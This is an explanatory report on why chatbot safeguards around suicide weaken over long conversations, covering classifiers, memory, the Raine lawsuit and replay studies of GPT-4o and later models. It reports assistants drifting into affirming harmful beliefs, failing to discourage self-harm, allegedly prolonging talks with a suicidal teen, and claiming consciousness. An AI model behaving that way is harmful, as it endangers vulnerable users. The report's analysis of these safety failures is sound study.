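# Why chatbot safeguards on suicide and self-harm weaken over long and repeated conversations

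## What the safeguards are and what it means for them to weaken

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a mathematical model that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Companies offer these assistants for homework, programming and office work, but people also turn to them for support with loneliness, grief and thoughts of suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that up to one in eight adolescents in the United States uses chatbots for this kind of support.

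The safeguards developers have built for these users work best in a short exchange in which someone states plainly that they want to die. They work less well over a long conversation or over several conversations. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said so in August 2025, and Saltz and Leibowicz describe it as a problem across the industry. This report calls the weakening "erosion", whatever its cause.

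Saltz, a consultant, and Leibowicz, of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, wrote their primer as preparatory reading for a workshop that OpenAI hosted in its New York offices in March 2026. The more than fifty participants included AI company staff, clinicians, and people who had lived through suicidal crises. The primer's account of the companies draws mostly on what they had published by February 2026, so it is a good guide to what they claim to do but a poorer one to how well it works.

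### How an assistant writes a reply

When a user sends a message, the software around the model builds one long text from the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), any notes saved from earlier chats, the conversation so far, and the new message. The model processes all of it and writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On the next turn (the user's next message and the assistant's reply), the software does the same with a slightly longer text.

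The model itself keeps nothing between turns. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request as "independent and stateless". To get a second joke that follows on from the first, a program has to send the first joke back with the request. Newer interfaces resend the old text automatically, but the model still processes it every time.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful help and to guide a person at risk toward support. It takes place before release and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. A conversation doesn't change the weights, so they are the same at turn 200 as at turn 1. But by then the model is responding to a much longer text, made up largely of its own earlier replies. When people say that safety training "degrades" during a chat, they are describing how an unchanged model responds to this growing text.

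That text is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account when it writes its next reply. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists a limit of a million tokens for the newer Claude models and 200,000 for the others. Once a conversation exceeds the limit, the chat software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Problems can begin well before that point, because accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, an effect engineers call context rot.

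Some products also have persistent memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It does not keep every detail, and according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant does not search the user's history for every response. A new chat therefore starts with only some information from the user's past, which the software selects mainly to make its answers helpful and personal.

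### What protects a user who mentions suicide

For a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, four licensed mental health professionals listed what a good reply contains. It should name the risk openly, express concern, encourage the person to seek help, give a specific resource such as a crisis line, and invite the person to keep talking. Santos and colleagues compared six leading models and found that few consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues (2025) applied the same list to the openly available model OLMo-2-32b. As users sent more signals of suicidal risk over several turns, the model became less likely to invite further conversation.

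A single research model is limited evidence about commercial products, but the finding shows that protection can weaken even when the chatbot gives no harmful advice. A reply may give a crisis number and then end the conversation, which Saltz and Leibowicz point out is not necessarily adequate support from a clinical point of view.

Safety training is the layer that acts on every reply. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, shift into supportive language, and direct people who express suicidal intent to a local crisis line. Anthropic wrote in a December 2025 post that it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers. The company judges what is appropriate from human feedback and its own conception of Claude's character. Because this layer works through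 the model, it can draw on the whole context window. A remark from sixty turns ago can still affect the reply, though nothing guarantees that it will.

A simpler safeguard is the system prompt, text placed at the start of the conversation. Anthropic publishes its system prompt, which includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations with care. The prompt stays at the start, unchanged by anything the user writes, so the distance between it and the newest message grows with every turn.

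Another safeguard is the classifier, a separate model that scores messages or replies for risk. Companies respond to high scores differently. OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's training, with stricter rules for minors. Anthropic shows a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. The banner can also appear when someone is writing fiction about suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Google's Gemini moves to crisis results without continuing the conversation, while Meta supplies a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm and leaves it to outside developers to switch it on.

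Every company in their comparison has filters that react to a single turn. It is harder to find out how much earlier text a classifier processes. Anthropic's classifier "scans the content of active conversations", which could mean the last message or all of them. OpenAI has been clearer about a related mechanism, in which ChatGPT passes sensitive messages to a more careful model mid-chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that this switching happens "on a per-message basis". Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced the statement on his blog. OpenAI may have changed the design since.

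Helpline numbers and banners appear only when the model writes them into a reply or a classifier triggers them, so a user whose message gets past both sees no helpline information.

The last layer is intervention by other people. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. OpenAI has since let adult users nominate a friend or relative in advance (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If an automated system finds signs of a serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a small trained team then reviews the case, ideally within an hour. If the team shares the concern, the contact receives a short notice without any of the chat's contents. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts.

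Human reviewers can look furthest back. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mostly with threats of violence, describes reviewers who weigh the surrounding conversation and patterns of behavior over time. But they look only at what an automated system has flagged. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit concerned with children and media, recently tested how this works on ChatGPT's teen accounts. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*, testers talked for up to an hour about suicidal thoughts and other sensitive subjects on new accounts, and the linked parents received no alert. Alerts arrived only for much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

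That pattern would fit a system that waits for evidence to accumulate, but the test can't confirm that explanation because the older accounts differed from the new ones in content as well as age. (The institute that ran the test receives some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation.) If the explanation is right, a layer that relies on a long history has its own weakness, because it may not respond during a user's first crisis.

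### Four ways to fail

An invented case illustrates how these layers can fail over time. Tomas, who is 26, has lost his job and opens a chat late one evening. In his second message he writes that on some nights he would rather not wake up. The chatbot responds well. It takes him seriously, gives him a crisis line, and asks whether he is safe tonight and whether there is someone he could call. A banner also appears above the reply. Tomas answers that he is only tired, and the talk moves on to job applications, the rent, his sister, and a band he used to play in. He returns to the same chat the next day, and it eventually reaches 150 turns.

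At turn 120 he writes that his sister would have an easier life without him to worry about. Clinicians listen for statements like this. In the interpersonal theory of suicide, which Saltz and Leibowicz outline, feeling like a burden and feeling that you don't belong anywhere can together lead to a wish to die. A skilled therapist would acknowledge the pain and then gently ask what evidence there is for the belief. Early in the conversation the model would probably have replied in a similar way. Now it matches the easy, affectionate tone of the last hundred turns, praises him for how well he understands his sister, and doesn't question the belief. This is an example of drift, a rise in the chance that any single reply is unsafe as the conversation grows.

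Suppose instead that the model does not get worse, so that reply 120 is as likely to be safe as reply 2. Tomas is still more likely to have received at least one unsafe reply than someone who stopped after five messages, because he has received 150 replies. This added risk from the number of replies alone is exposure, and even a small risk per reply adds up quickly. A study that counts failures per conversation will still find that long chats are more dangerous, and its readers may wrongly conclude that the model deteriorates.

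Warning signs can also be too weak individually to trigger a safeguard. Over the two days, Tomas asks who might look after his dog for a long while, whether his sister could take over the lease, and how to begin a letter to her. Someone about to move abroad might ask the same things. A classifier that scores messages one at a time would correctly give each of these a low score. The risk becomes clear when the questions are read together, along with what he wrote on the first evening.

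In November 2025, Common Sense Media described failures of this type in tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI that it ran with psychiatrists from Stanford. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the assistants did better with explicit crisis messages but missed what the testers called "breadcrumbs" when symptoms emerged gradually, because they handled each message separately. All four assistants have had newer models since, but the difficulty has not gone away. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI gave it as the reason for new safety measures.

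A more sensitive classifier would also react to more harmless questions. In a comparison for the RAND Corporation that Saltz and Leibowicz cite, McBain and colleagues (2025) found Gemini so cautious that it would not say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. Even trained clinicians are bad at predicting suicide. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Partnership on AI's follow-up to the primer, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, also rates the predictive power of any assessment as low. A system that raised an alarm over every question about a dog and a lease would be wrong nearly every time.

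Five days later Tomas starts a new chat and asks for help with the letter to his sister. The model has a few notes from memory saying that he is looking for work, has a dog and plays the guitar, but they don't include what he disclosed on the first evening. The assistant corrects his commas and suggests a warmer closing line. Nothing is wrong with this reply given the text the model received, and a better-trained model or a more accurate classifier would not have done much more with the same text.

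The same loss can happen within a single chat if the opening messages drop out of the context window or a summary omits them. This should be less common with today's largest windows. At a generous 400 tokens a turn, Tomas's 150 turns come to 60,000 tokens, well under even the smaller limit that Anthropic gives, although a chat product might not use the model's full window. Between chats, the loss is normal unless a feature prevents it. OpenAI now has such a feature for ChatGPT, called safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes on earlier safety-relevant context.

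The remedy depends on which of the four failures has occurred. Repeating the safety instructions during the chat might counter drift, but it can't bring back a disclosure made in another conversation. Carrying notes between chats doesn't help someone whose whole crisis takes place in one conversation. Several of the failures can also happen together, as they do to Tomas, and it isn't always possible to tell them apart from a transcript. The reply at turn 120 is equally consistent with a model that had been getting worse for hours and with one that was as reliable as ever and failed once. To find out which it was, someone would have to run the same conversation many times and compare the replies at turn 2 with those at turn 120.

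## What the wrongful-death cases brought out and what developers admitted

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. On August 26 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* the same day, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* covered both. The post and the suit are different kinds of evidence, because in the post OpenAI describes its own product in general, while in the suit the Raines make claims about their son's conversations and blame the company for his death.

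### The post of August 26, 2025

OpenAI wrote, without mentioning the Raines, that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had persuaded it to publish earlier than planned. In a single paragraph on long conversations, it said that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." OpenAI's example was a user who gets a hotline number, as intended, on first mentioning suicidal intent, but many messages later might get an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A company spokesperson gave reporters nearly the same wording that day and offered condolences to the family.

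OpenAI made a firmer promise about long conversations than about separate ones. It said it was already strengthening its protections so that they would hold in a long chat, but was only researching ways to make the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. The safety summaries came later. OpenAI also admitted a problem unrelated to conversation length. Its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how severe it was, and OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

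The post gives no failure rate for short or long conversations, and no number of messages or hours after which safeguards begin to weaken. Its wording is so hedged ("can sometimes", "may", "might eventually") that it would fit a failure in one long chat in ten or in one in a million. OpenAI also gave no cause, since "degrade" only describes a result. It did not say when it found out either, and "We have learned over time" could mean weeks or years, a difference that matters a good deal in court.

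### What the Raine family alleges

The parents' lawyers made their allegations in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025) and expanded them that October in the firm's *First Amended Complaint*. The lawyers chose which of Adam's messages to quote, and no jury had weighed the allegations when the court paused the case in February 2026.

According to the family, Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late fall. His use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. Eventually he and the chatbot were exchanging more than 650 messages a day, which is consistent with the complaint's claim that he sent over 300 in a single day. Those 300 messages are about twice as many turns in one day as the invented Tomas had in two. The lawyers blame the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They allege that it favored replies that prolonged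 the conversation, so when he mentioned suicide it expressed concern and then kept talking.

They also allege that OpenAI's moderation classifiers flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week in April. Adam told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts in the weeks before he died and uploaded photographs of injuries. The family says that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

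It isn't clear whether OpenAI's systems recorded these scores at the time or the lawyers produced them later by running the company's publicly available moderation tool on Adam's chats. If OpenAI had the scores at the time, it failed to act on warnings, which can happen at any point in a conversation and is a different problem from safeguards weakening over time. The lawyers also say that the last image Adam uploaded scored zero for self-harm risk, even though months of conversation had made its meaning plain. That looks more like the failure to recognize accumulating signs of risk that psychiatrists found in their tests of chatbots.

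OpenAI had turned ChatGPT's memory feature on by default, and Adam left it on. The lawyers allege that it stored his age, his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline", and details of his beliefs and tastes, which the model then used to sound like a confidant. They say that despite having these warning signs, the model treated each new request as innocent because OpenAI's rules required it to "assume best intentions". Tomas's second chat, by contrast, went wrong because the saved notes left out what he had disclosed.

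The amended complaint focuses mainly on changes to OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines listed self-harm as content ChatGPT should refuse to produce. On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the company replaced them with the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Under the new rules, when mental health came up, the assistant should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The family says Adam's use then soared, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language.

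The rules the lawyers quote are milder than their reading of them. The 2022 category covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a boy who says life is meaningless isn't obviously asking for that. The lawyers acknowledge that both later versions still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. Staying in the conversation isn't reckless in itself either. The clinicians whose criteria Santos and colleagues used wanted a good reply to invite the person to keep talking. But clinicians disagree on how much a chatbot should do. The lawyers cite a September 2025 open letter from another group, which recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell any suicidal user that it isn't human and cannot give the support they need, and direct them to people who can. The growth in Adam's use after February would fit a harmful rule change, but it would also fit a teenager becoming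 more unwell.

### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed his misuse of the chatbot (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*, Guardian). Its argument on causation was conditional. "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed", OpenAI argued, Adam's misuse or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had caused the harm or contributed to it (*From murders to suicides*, Hindustan Times, citing NBC News). Lawyers often plead this way, denying that there was a cause and then saying who would be at fault if there were one.

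OpenAI also relied on the chat history, in which ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), a summary of the filing. The company cited messages in which he said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

OpenAI took a softer tone in public. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), posted the same day, calls such cases "tragic and complex" and promises to start with the facts and argue respectfully. OpenAI said its court answer included difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances, and that the family had quoted selective portions of his chats. LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death* also reports that the company stressed the need for context. OpenAI gave the full transcripts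 to the court under seal, so the public can't check either side's choice of excerpts.

According to the family's own complaint, Adam told ChatGPT in April 2025 that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, before ChatGPT existed. So the chatbot probably did not give him his first suicidal thoughts. It could still have contributed to his death, because most people who think about suicide do not die by it, and what happens to them after the thoughts begin can affect whether they do.

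Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), he objected to the argument that Adam had broken the terms of use by engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." The misuse defense is weak here because OpenAI would have trouble calling a long conversation with a suicidal user unforeseeable. Three months earlier, it had written that people turn to ChatGPT in acute crises and that long conversations can wear down its protections.

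Both sides' numbers can be true, because ChatGPT could have referred Adam to a crisis line more than 100 times and still have given him dangerous replies in between. The family concedes that some of the replies it objects to included crisis resources.

### The other suits and where they stand

In October 2024, before the Raine case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders. Her lawyers call the case the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so there was no verdict on whether a chatbot had caused his death.

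Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI faced seven more suits in November 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, even people with no earlier mental health problems. Four were wrongful-death claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of those who died as 17, 23, 26 and 48. The lawyers behind all seven suits blamed much the same design features as the Raines had, including "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" and a habit of affirming whatever the user felt. These features do not depend on safety training degrading during a chat.

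On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought twelve California cases, including Raine, into one coordinated proceeding. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The Raines may have objected because theirs was the oldest case and had the most to lose from a delay. The judge paused all twelve cases until the state assigned a trial judge, and in the meantime he barred discovery motions (disputes over what evidence each side must hand over) and challenges to the complaints. OpenAI wrote soon afterwards that it expected the assignment within days, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they would file more cases. The order is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT caused anyone harm.

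A ruling in April bears more directly on causation but doesn't settle it. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after weeks of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. His mother's estate sued in state court and his own in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the federal case as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he refused because whether the chatbot's behavior caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide. If causation can need a separate answer for each death, a general statement about a product can hardly show what caused either one.

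Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported that a Canadian mother sued in California in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide. This appears to be Carrier v. OpenAI, which the advocacy group Tech Justice Law brought. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* seems to describe the same case, in which the mother blames the chatbot's design.

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, makes the clearest claim about months of use. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced their suit in October, along with two others over mental health harms. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say he had used ChatGPT occasionally for almost three years, mostly for homework and hobbies, and began asking it about Stoic philosophy in January 2026. They allege that over the next three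 months it led him toward nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. On March 30 he asked it directly about ending his life, and died 23 days later. His parents say OpenAI never alerted them.

The family also says that Lebanese police found no history of mental illness and identified prolonged exposure to personalized, AI-generated philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. If the police did conclude this, their finding would be unusual evidence because it would come from neither the family nor the company. So far, though, only the family's account of it is public, and an investigator's opinion about a contributing factor is not a test of the chatbot's behavior.

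State governments have sued too. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office brought a case in the public interest under common law and the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about its products. The suits cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide or failed to discourage it, but they also cover bad medical advice, children's data and autonomous agents that commit computer crimes.

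There is no official count of the suits against OpenAI, but there are at least 29 and probably more: the twelve coordinated cases, the nine state suits, five private suits from October, the federal Soelberg case, the Canadian mother's suit and one by the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Many don't concern suicide. One of the October plaintiffs, for example, says that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Tech Justice Law expects its new cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

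### From a general admission to one death

The Raines' lawyers use OpenAI's post in two conflicting ways. They first present it as an admission that the company knew its protections broke down in ordinary use and hid this from customers. They support this with OpenAI's own test results, in which GPT-4o did worse in whole conversations than on single questions. But later in the complaint they call the story of gradual degradation "a distraction meant to conceal the real problem", which they identify as the decision to relax the rules. They say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in a first exchange.

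Lawyers may argue in the alternative, and the two uses serve different claims. The post helps with the claim that OpenAI failed to warn users, which depends partly on what the company knew. A deliberate rule change better supports the claim that the design was defective than a flaw the company says it was trying to fix. The two are hard to combine as an explanation of what happened to Adam, though, because if the replies were unsafe from the first exchange, they did not need a long conversation to become unsafe. OpenAI could quote the family's own words against any argument that erosion of the safeguards caused the death.

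The post is also weaker evidence of earlier knowledge than it looks. Adam died four months before OpenAI published it, so the family has to show what the company knew by April 2025, and "learned over time" does not establish that. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's statement that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time", but that statement was about an update released in late April, two weeks after Adam's death. The Habib family has an easier task on this point because their son died eight months after the post, when OpenAI could no longer say it was unaware of the problem. In October 2025, between the post and his death, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax restrictions in most cases.

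Showing whether safeguards weakened in one person's chats would take the complete, dated logs, including the system prompt and any notes the software added from memory. Reviewers could mark every message that called for a protective reply, check whether it got one, and see whether the share of protective replies fell as each conversation grew. OpenAI's total of more than 100 referrals and the family's count of flagged messages can't settle this, because neither total shows where in the conversations the safeguards failed. If the referrals came early in Adam's chats and then became less frequent, that would match the pattern in OpenAI's post, but if they were as patchy at the start as at the end, the safeguards were weak throughout.

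Even a cluster of bad replies near the end might be chance. At the volume the family describes, Adam would have received about 325 replies a day. If the model never got worse and one reply in a thousand was unsafe (an invented rate), he would have had about a 28 percent chance of at least one unsafe reply on any given day, and about 90 percent over a week. To tell whether the safeguards weakened or he simply received a great many replies, someone would need to rerun the critical moments repeatedly on the version of GPT-4o that Adam used, both with the full history and with only the latest message. OpenAI is best placed to do that, if it has kept that version and the logs.

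Even a clear result would not settle whether the chatbot caused the death. California juries are generally asked whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and it need not have been the only one. Most of the relevant evidence here is outside the chat logs. Clinicians would look at Adam's history, what he told other people and what they did, and whether he found the same information elsewhere. They would also ask whether what he did followed from what the chatbot had told him. The Raines allege that it did, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

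Someone's use of a chatbot before suicide is, by itself, weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death. In a September 2025 interview that the family's lawyers cite, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. He extrapolated from the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT rather than counting cases. Because so many people use ChatGPT, many who die by suicide will have used it recently even if it never harms anyone. By the same estimate, ChatGPT may often have a chance to help, so even a small weakening of its safeguards could matter.

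The state suits avoid much of this difficulty. A consumer-protection case depends largely on whether OpenAI misled the public about safety, which a state can argue without proving why a particular person died. A general admission is direct evidence on that question, at least for OpenAI's public statements before August 2025, if the states can show that the company already knew of the problem.

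## How the weakening is measured and how large it is

Suppose each reply from a chatbot has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, however long the conversation gets. Someone who receives five replies has about a 2.5% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply. The chance is nearly 10% after 20 replies and about 63% after 200. The safeguards in this example never weaken, so the chance rises only because the person receives more replies.

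If each reply has a 0.995 probability of being safe, the chance that 200 in a row are safe is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37. About 63% of 200-reply conversations would therefore contain at least one unsafe reply. In general, if a model fails at a rate p, the chance of at least one failure in n replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula assumes that replies fail independently. Real failures probably cluster, because an unsafe reply becomes part of the text the model processes on the next turn. At the same average rate, clustering would mean that fewer than 63% of these conversations go wrong, but those that do would contain more unsafe replies on average.

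Now suppose the model does drift, and its failure rate climbs steadily from 0.5% at the first reply to 1.5% at the 200th. The chance of at least one failure over the 200 replies rises to about 87%, the same as for a model that fails at a constant 1%. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare failure rates at different points in a conversation, using comparable user messages, because people in trouble often disclose more as they go on. A model that handles a vague remark well at turn 3 might handle a frank one badly at any turn.

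### Three ways to test a long conversation

Many researchers use a second language model to play the user. It talks with the chatbot for a set number of turns, and people or another model grade the chatbot's replies. Thousands of these conversations cost little, and because the chatbot writes its own side, the test can show whether it starts giving harmful replies on its own. But the simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes, so when late replies are worse than early ones, the chatbot's safeguards may have weakened or the simulated user may have become more demanding.

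In a replay test, the researcher sends a model an existing conversation as if the model had written the assistant's side, and scores only the next reply. Any model can receive the same conversation, cut to any length, so the researcher can see how the history alone affects the reply. A replay can't show whether the model would ever have reached that point. The history often comes from an older, less careful model, and a better one might have steered the conversation elsewhere fifty turns earlier.

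Testers can also audit the live product by opening an account and talking to the chatbot as a user would, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT's teen accounts. An audit covers everything the company has put around the model, including the system prompt, the classifiers and any switching between models. Simulated and replayed conversations usually go through the API instead, the connection software developers use to send text to a model. But audits are slow, and a company can change the product before anyone repeats them.

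### What a longer history does to the next reply

Researchers have studied long conversations mostly in connection with delusions, false beliefs that a person holds despite strong evidence, such as the conviction that a chatbot has become conscious. That makes much of the evidence indirect for suicide. But one replay study includes a direct measure. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real chat logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm from their use of chatbots. The logs held 391,562 messages, and GPT-4o had written about nine in ten of the chatbot's replies. (OpenAI and Google helped to fund the work.)

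Moore and colleagues cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages and kept 589 of them after eight team members checked candidates by hand. For every user message in a window, they gave the model being tested the original transcript up to that point and scored its reply. They then discarded the reply and continued from the original transcript, so one bad reply couldn't affect the next.

Another model, GPT-5.1, acted as the judge. It rated each reply from 0 to 10 for how clearly it showed one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm. A rating at or above a cutoff, which was 5 for the behaviors related to harm, counted as 1 and anything lower as 0. The score for a behavior is

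S = Σs ÷ ΣU

where s is the 1 or 0 for each reply and U is the number of replies scored in each window. In other words, S is the share of all scored replies that showed the behavior. The 40 windows for discouraging self-harm produced about 350 replies, so a score of 70% means that around 245 of them discouraged it.

In earlier checks, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 79.8% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.51 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Moore and colleagues also report 77.9% agreement, which seems to belong to a Google model they tried as a judge. If the judge makes the same mistakes at every conversation length, a decline will look smaller than it is. If it makes more mistakes when it has more text to process, it could show a decline that isn't there. This is possible because the judge receives the earlier messages along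 with the reply.

In the main result for self-harm, the model failed to discourage it in 30.0% of replies to people who had expressed suicidal thoughts, when tested with the ordinary short windows of conversation. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the failure rate to 41.1%. Those messages amount to about 175 turns, slightly more than the whole of Tomas's chat. Moore and colleagues don't name the model beside these figures, but it is almost certainly GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. It is the only model for which they report results with added history, and elsewhere they give its rate of discouraging self-harm as 70.0%, which matches the 30.0% failure rate.

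The difference between models was larger than the effect of length. On the short windows, GPT-4o discouraged self-harm in 30.0% of replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 37.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 47.4%. GPT-5.4 did better with 350 extra messages than any model outside its family did without them.

The 30.0% and 41.1% figures are not quite rates of failing people in danger, because Moore and colleagues scored the reply to every user message in a window, and some of those messages may not have called for discouragement. The increase is therefore more informative than either figure alone, but it also has weaknesses. The 40 windows come from six people. Only conversations that had already run for 350 messages could supply the longer histories, so the two percentages don't cover the same set of windows, and the longest conversations may also have been the most difficult. Moore and colleagues repeated the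 comparison with a constant set of windows for violence and for delusional replies, but they show no such check for self-harm.

They did test another explanation. A longer history contains more of the assistant's earlier replies, and a model might simply imitate them. If the assistant in the logs had stopped discouraging self-harm, the new model might stop too, and the number of messages wouldn't matter in itself. Moore and colleagues separated the two with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant:

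y = α + β₁(N ÷ 100) + β₂(p ÷ 0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if a reply shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the assistant's earlier replies that showed the behavior. The baseline is α, β₁ is the change for every 100 added messages, β₂ is the change for every ten-percentage-point rise in p, and ε is what N and p don't explain.

With the same behavior in earlier replies held constant, each 100 added messages lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 percentage points. They also raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 points and the rate of replies claiming a personal bond with the user by about 6. Length therefore seems to have an effect beyond the assistant repeating its earlier behavior. But the control doesn't account for other changes in the assistant's replies, such as steadily growing warmth or flattery, or for what the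 user had written.

The regression found no clear change in how often replies facilitated self-harm or violence with a longer history. On the short windows, GPT-5.4 facilitated self-harm in none of about 200 replies. But replies with a longer history said something protective less often, which fits the finding by Judd and colleagues that a model less often invited suicidal users to keep talking as the warning signs mounted. Checking only for dangerous instructions would have missed this effect.

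The test could also have missed a rare failure. If GPT-5.4 facilitated self-harm in one of every 200 replies on average, there would still be a 37% chance of finding no case in 200 replies. A user who received 200 replies would have a 63% chance of getting at least one such reply.

### Models that become safer

Conversation history doesn't change every model's behavior in the same direction. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models using one long conversation. In it, a researcher played Lee, an invented man with depression who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, and talked to GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT for 116 turns. By the end, the assistant had taken a name and claimed to be conscious. The researchers sent each model the same 12 worrying messages, including a plan to stop psychiatric medication, under three conditions: with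 no history, after the first 50 turns and after all 116. Human coders who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behavior.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with the full conversation, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast was already the riskiest model with no history, at 1.65. Its further rise was not statistically significant, so a test that looked only for deterioration would have understated its risk. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave significantly more protective replies as the history grew.

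This makes sense if a model can use the history as evidence, since a long record of a man losing touch with reality is a stronger reason to worry about him than a single strange message. It also makes the result harder to compare with Moore and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company as GPT-5.2 Instant, discouraged harm less when it had more history. In Lee's conversation, the later turns are the most alarming, so evidence of danger grows with length. Moore and colleagues kept the recent messages the same and added older ones, which might contain little about the danger. Neither group tested the other's model, so the results could also differ because the models are different.

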